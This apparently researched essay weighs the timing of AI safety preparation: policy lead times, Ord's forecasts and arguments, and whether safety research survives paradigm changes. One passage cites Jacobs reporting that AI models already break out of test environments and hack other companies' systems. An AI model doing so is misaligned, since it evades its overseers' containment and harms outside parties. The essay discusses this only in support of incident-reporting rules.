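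Lead times for preparation vary from weeks to decades. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

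Congress would first have to pass the proposed AI safety legislation. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November and were still asking experts for advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). After a law passes, officials still have to work out how to apply it. California passed its law on advanced AI in September 2025, and more than a year later Ziosi and colleagues were still discussing the state's choices about implementing it in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

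Other preparations take longer. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including writing and publishing it. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

| Preparation | Lead time | Chance AI comes first if the median wait is 9 years | Chance if it is 50 years |
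|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring outside auditors | About a month | 1% | 0.2% |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months after it passes | 14% | 3% |
| An influential book | 5 years | 36% | 9% |
| A new field of research | 10 years | 53% | 17% |

If Congress took a year to pass the act, its lead time would be two and a half years, and the 14% would rise to 22%.

These figures depend on the formula as well as the median. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038. For a median wait of 12 years, the formula gives a 29% chance of arrival within five years, but Ord puts that chance at only about 20%. A full forecast, if available, is a better guide than the formula.

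The benefit of starting today is how much lower the chance of being too late is than if people start later. The table gives only the chances if people start today. If they wait five years before beginning a five-year project, the chance that AI comes first rises from 36% to 53% when the median is nine years, and from 9% to 17% when the median is fifty years. So even someone whose median is fifty years would add about eight percentage points to the chance of being too late by waiting, unless they can rule out an early arrival.

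### What can people gain by waiting?

Work done later may be better, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) calls this problem "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work much easier.

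The formula shows how much more useful a project must become to justify waiting. With a median wait of nine years, a five-year project that starts now has a 9/14, or 64%, chance of finishing before AI arrives. One that starts in five years has a 9/19, or 47%, chance. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it makes the work more than 19/14, or 1.36, times as useful. With a median of fifty years, that threshold falls to 1.09.

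Ord thought the gain could be far larger. He wrote that it was "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If the work became ten times as useful after 25 years, a five-year project started then would have only a 9/39, or 23%, chance of finishing in time, but its expected value would still be about 3.6 times that of one started now.

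This is a strong reason for an individual researcher to wait, but it would be a bad rule for everyone to follow. If all researchers waited 25 years and AI came in ten, they would have nothing ready. The first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements, so some early work can be very valuable even if most work should come later.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early, because more people will probably work on the later risks when they are closer. For AI, it suggests that early arrival may receive too little attention even if it is unlikely, because nobody will get another chance to prepare for it.

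Suppose AI has a 20% chance of coming early and an 80% chance of coming late. Suppose also that researchers will have done 100 years' worth of safety work if it comes early and 2,000 if it comes late. If the benefit of one more year's work is inversely proportional to the total, an extra year aimed at early AI is worth 0.2/100 = 0.002, and an extra year aimed at late AI is worth 0.8/2,000 = 0.0004. The work on early AI is worth five times as much, although early AI is only a quarter as likely.

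#### Waiting for a clear sign

Governments could wait to act until AGI is visibly close only if that left them enough time. Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of a new method becoming impressive. If he is right, Congress would have to pass the SAFE AI Act within about six months of that point for its main measures to be in place in time, and a new field of research started then would come far too late.

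Ord also doubts that the uncertainty will go away before AI is nearly here. He compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor should at least have an evacuation plan, though the comparison doesn't show that she should evacuate the town today.

#### Other uses of the effort

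Preparing for AGI takes time that people could spend on other problems. Toner recalls that people who thought AGI was far off wanted to focus on the harm existing systems were already doing through bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. If AGI is eighty years away, a researcher who spends a career preparing for it may achieve very little and miss the chance to do a great deal of good elsewhere.

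The trade-off is smaller when a measure is useful before AGI arrives. Jacobs defends the SAFE AI Act partly by pointing out that companies' models already break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Rules on reporting such incidents would be worth having even if AI never improved again. Research that applies only to superintelligence is harder to justify this way.

Calling for urgent preparation can also backfire. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* that if many years pass without the dramatic changes that safety advocates talk about, people may stop listening to them. Someone who asks for emergency measures because they expect AGI by 2028 may find it harder to persuade people in 2035, when the danger could be closer.

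### Which work should come first?

Ord argued in a 2014 essay that direct research on a specific danger is usually better done later, but that some other work is better done early. Finding out sooner that a field is heading in the wrong direction prevents more wasted effort. A researcher who trains early can use the training for longer. Money and political influence are also worth building up early, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter most.

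Recruiting can have the largest effect, since new recruits may bring in others. Ord suggests that an hour spent on building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. If each person's contribution grew by 20% a year, one hour would become about 95 hours after 25 years (1.2²⁵), but only 2.5 after five. Recruiting is therefore much more valuable if AI arrives late. There is also a risk that a movement that grows too fast will lose its original aims or collapse.

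When Ord wrote this in 2014, the median date surveyed experts gave for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. He recommended concentrating on recruitment, training and setting priorities for the next decade, and on specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, and his own median date is now only 12 years away. By his reasoning, much more of the effort should go into direct research today than in 2014.

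He made exceptions even then. Some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is real, and it can make a new field respectable enough to attract other scientists. Research with many steps that must be done in order also has to start early, though he was least certain about this reason. The business examples he knew of took only a couple of years.

In 2026 Ord still thinks people who work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book that takes five years to write keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have if there is a one-in-five chance that AI will arrive first. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

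A commenter in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* disagrees about where most people should put their effort. The commenter gives AI a 25% chance of doing all AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. This person argues that work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI is late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI is early. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes the related point that people can target their efforts better when a danger is close. Both are reasons to prepare for early AI first, but they depend on the work still applying if AI turns out to need a new paradigm.

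### Does safety work survive a change of paradigm?

Some early safety research has remained useful as AI systems changed. In June 2017, the same month that the transformer appeared, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the AI practised until the network rated its behaviour highly. OpenAI later used the same method to make language models follow instructions, and as part of ChatGPT's training. The method also worked for language models because it only required people to compare two pieces of behaviour, whatever kind of system produced them.

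Other work carried over only in part to language models. Chris Olah and colleagues studied image-recognition networks and found groups of artificial neurons that detect curves or the parts of a car. When they turned to language models, they kept the aim of breaking a network into understandable parts but needed new mathematics for the transformer.

Work that assumes a particular design can lose most of its practical use if AI is built differently. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how an AI that reasons by formal proof could trust a successor it had designed. LLMs don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so the people who train them have had little direct use for the results. Defenders of such research would say that its purpose was to understand the problem, not to supply a method for the next product.

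The loss from a new paradigm may be smaller than sceptics expect. Suppose that a piece of safety research on LLMs would be a quarter as useful for whatever replaces them. Using Alexander's 60% chance that AI needs a new paradigm, the research keeps

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%

of its value. With Marcus's 90%, it keeps about 33%. The quarter is invented, and for some projects the true figure may be close to zero. But even a critic who is nearly sure that LLMs are a dead end would have to multiply the value of such research by about a third, which may still leave it worth doing.

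Laws can depend on a paradigm too. California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card is enough for AGI, the law would not cover the AGI he expects. At 10¹⁴ calculations a second, such a card would do about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the law's threshold. Legislators could instead define the models by their abilities, but regulators would then have to test each model, which is harder than counting calculations.

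Agreements with particular companies may not last. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no transformers or LLMs, and that by 2035 a financial crash could have removed some of today's leading AI companies. By then, export controls might also have helped China overtake the United States in making chips, by giving it 13 years to build its own industry. He recommends less enthusiasm for plans that depend on the details of the present world. A government that trains its own staff to evaluate AI would still have those people if the leading company changed, though they would have to learn how the new systems worked.
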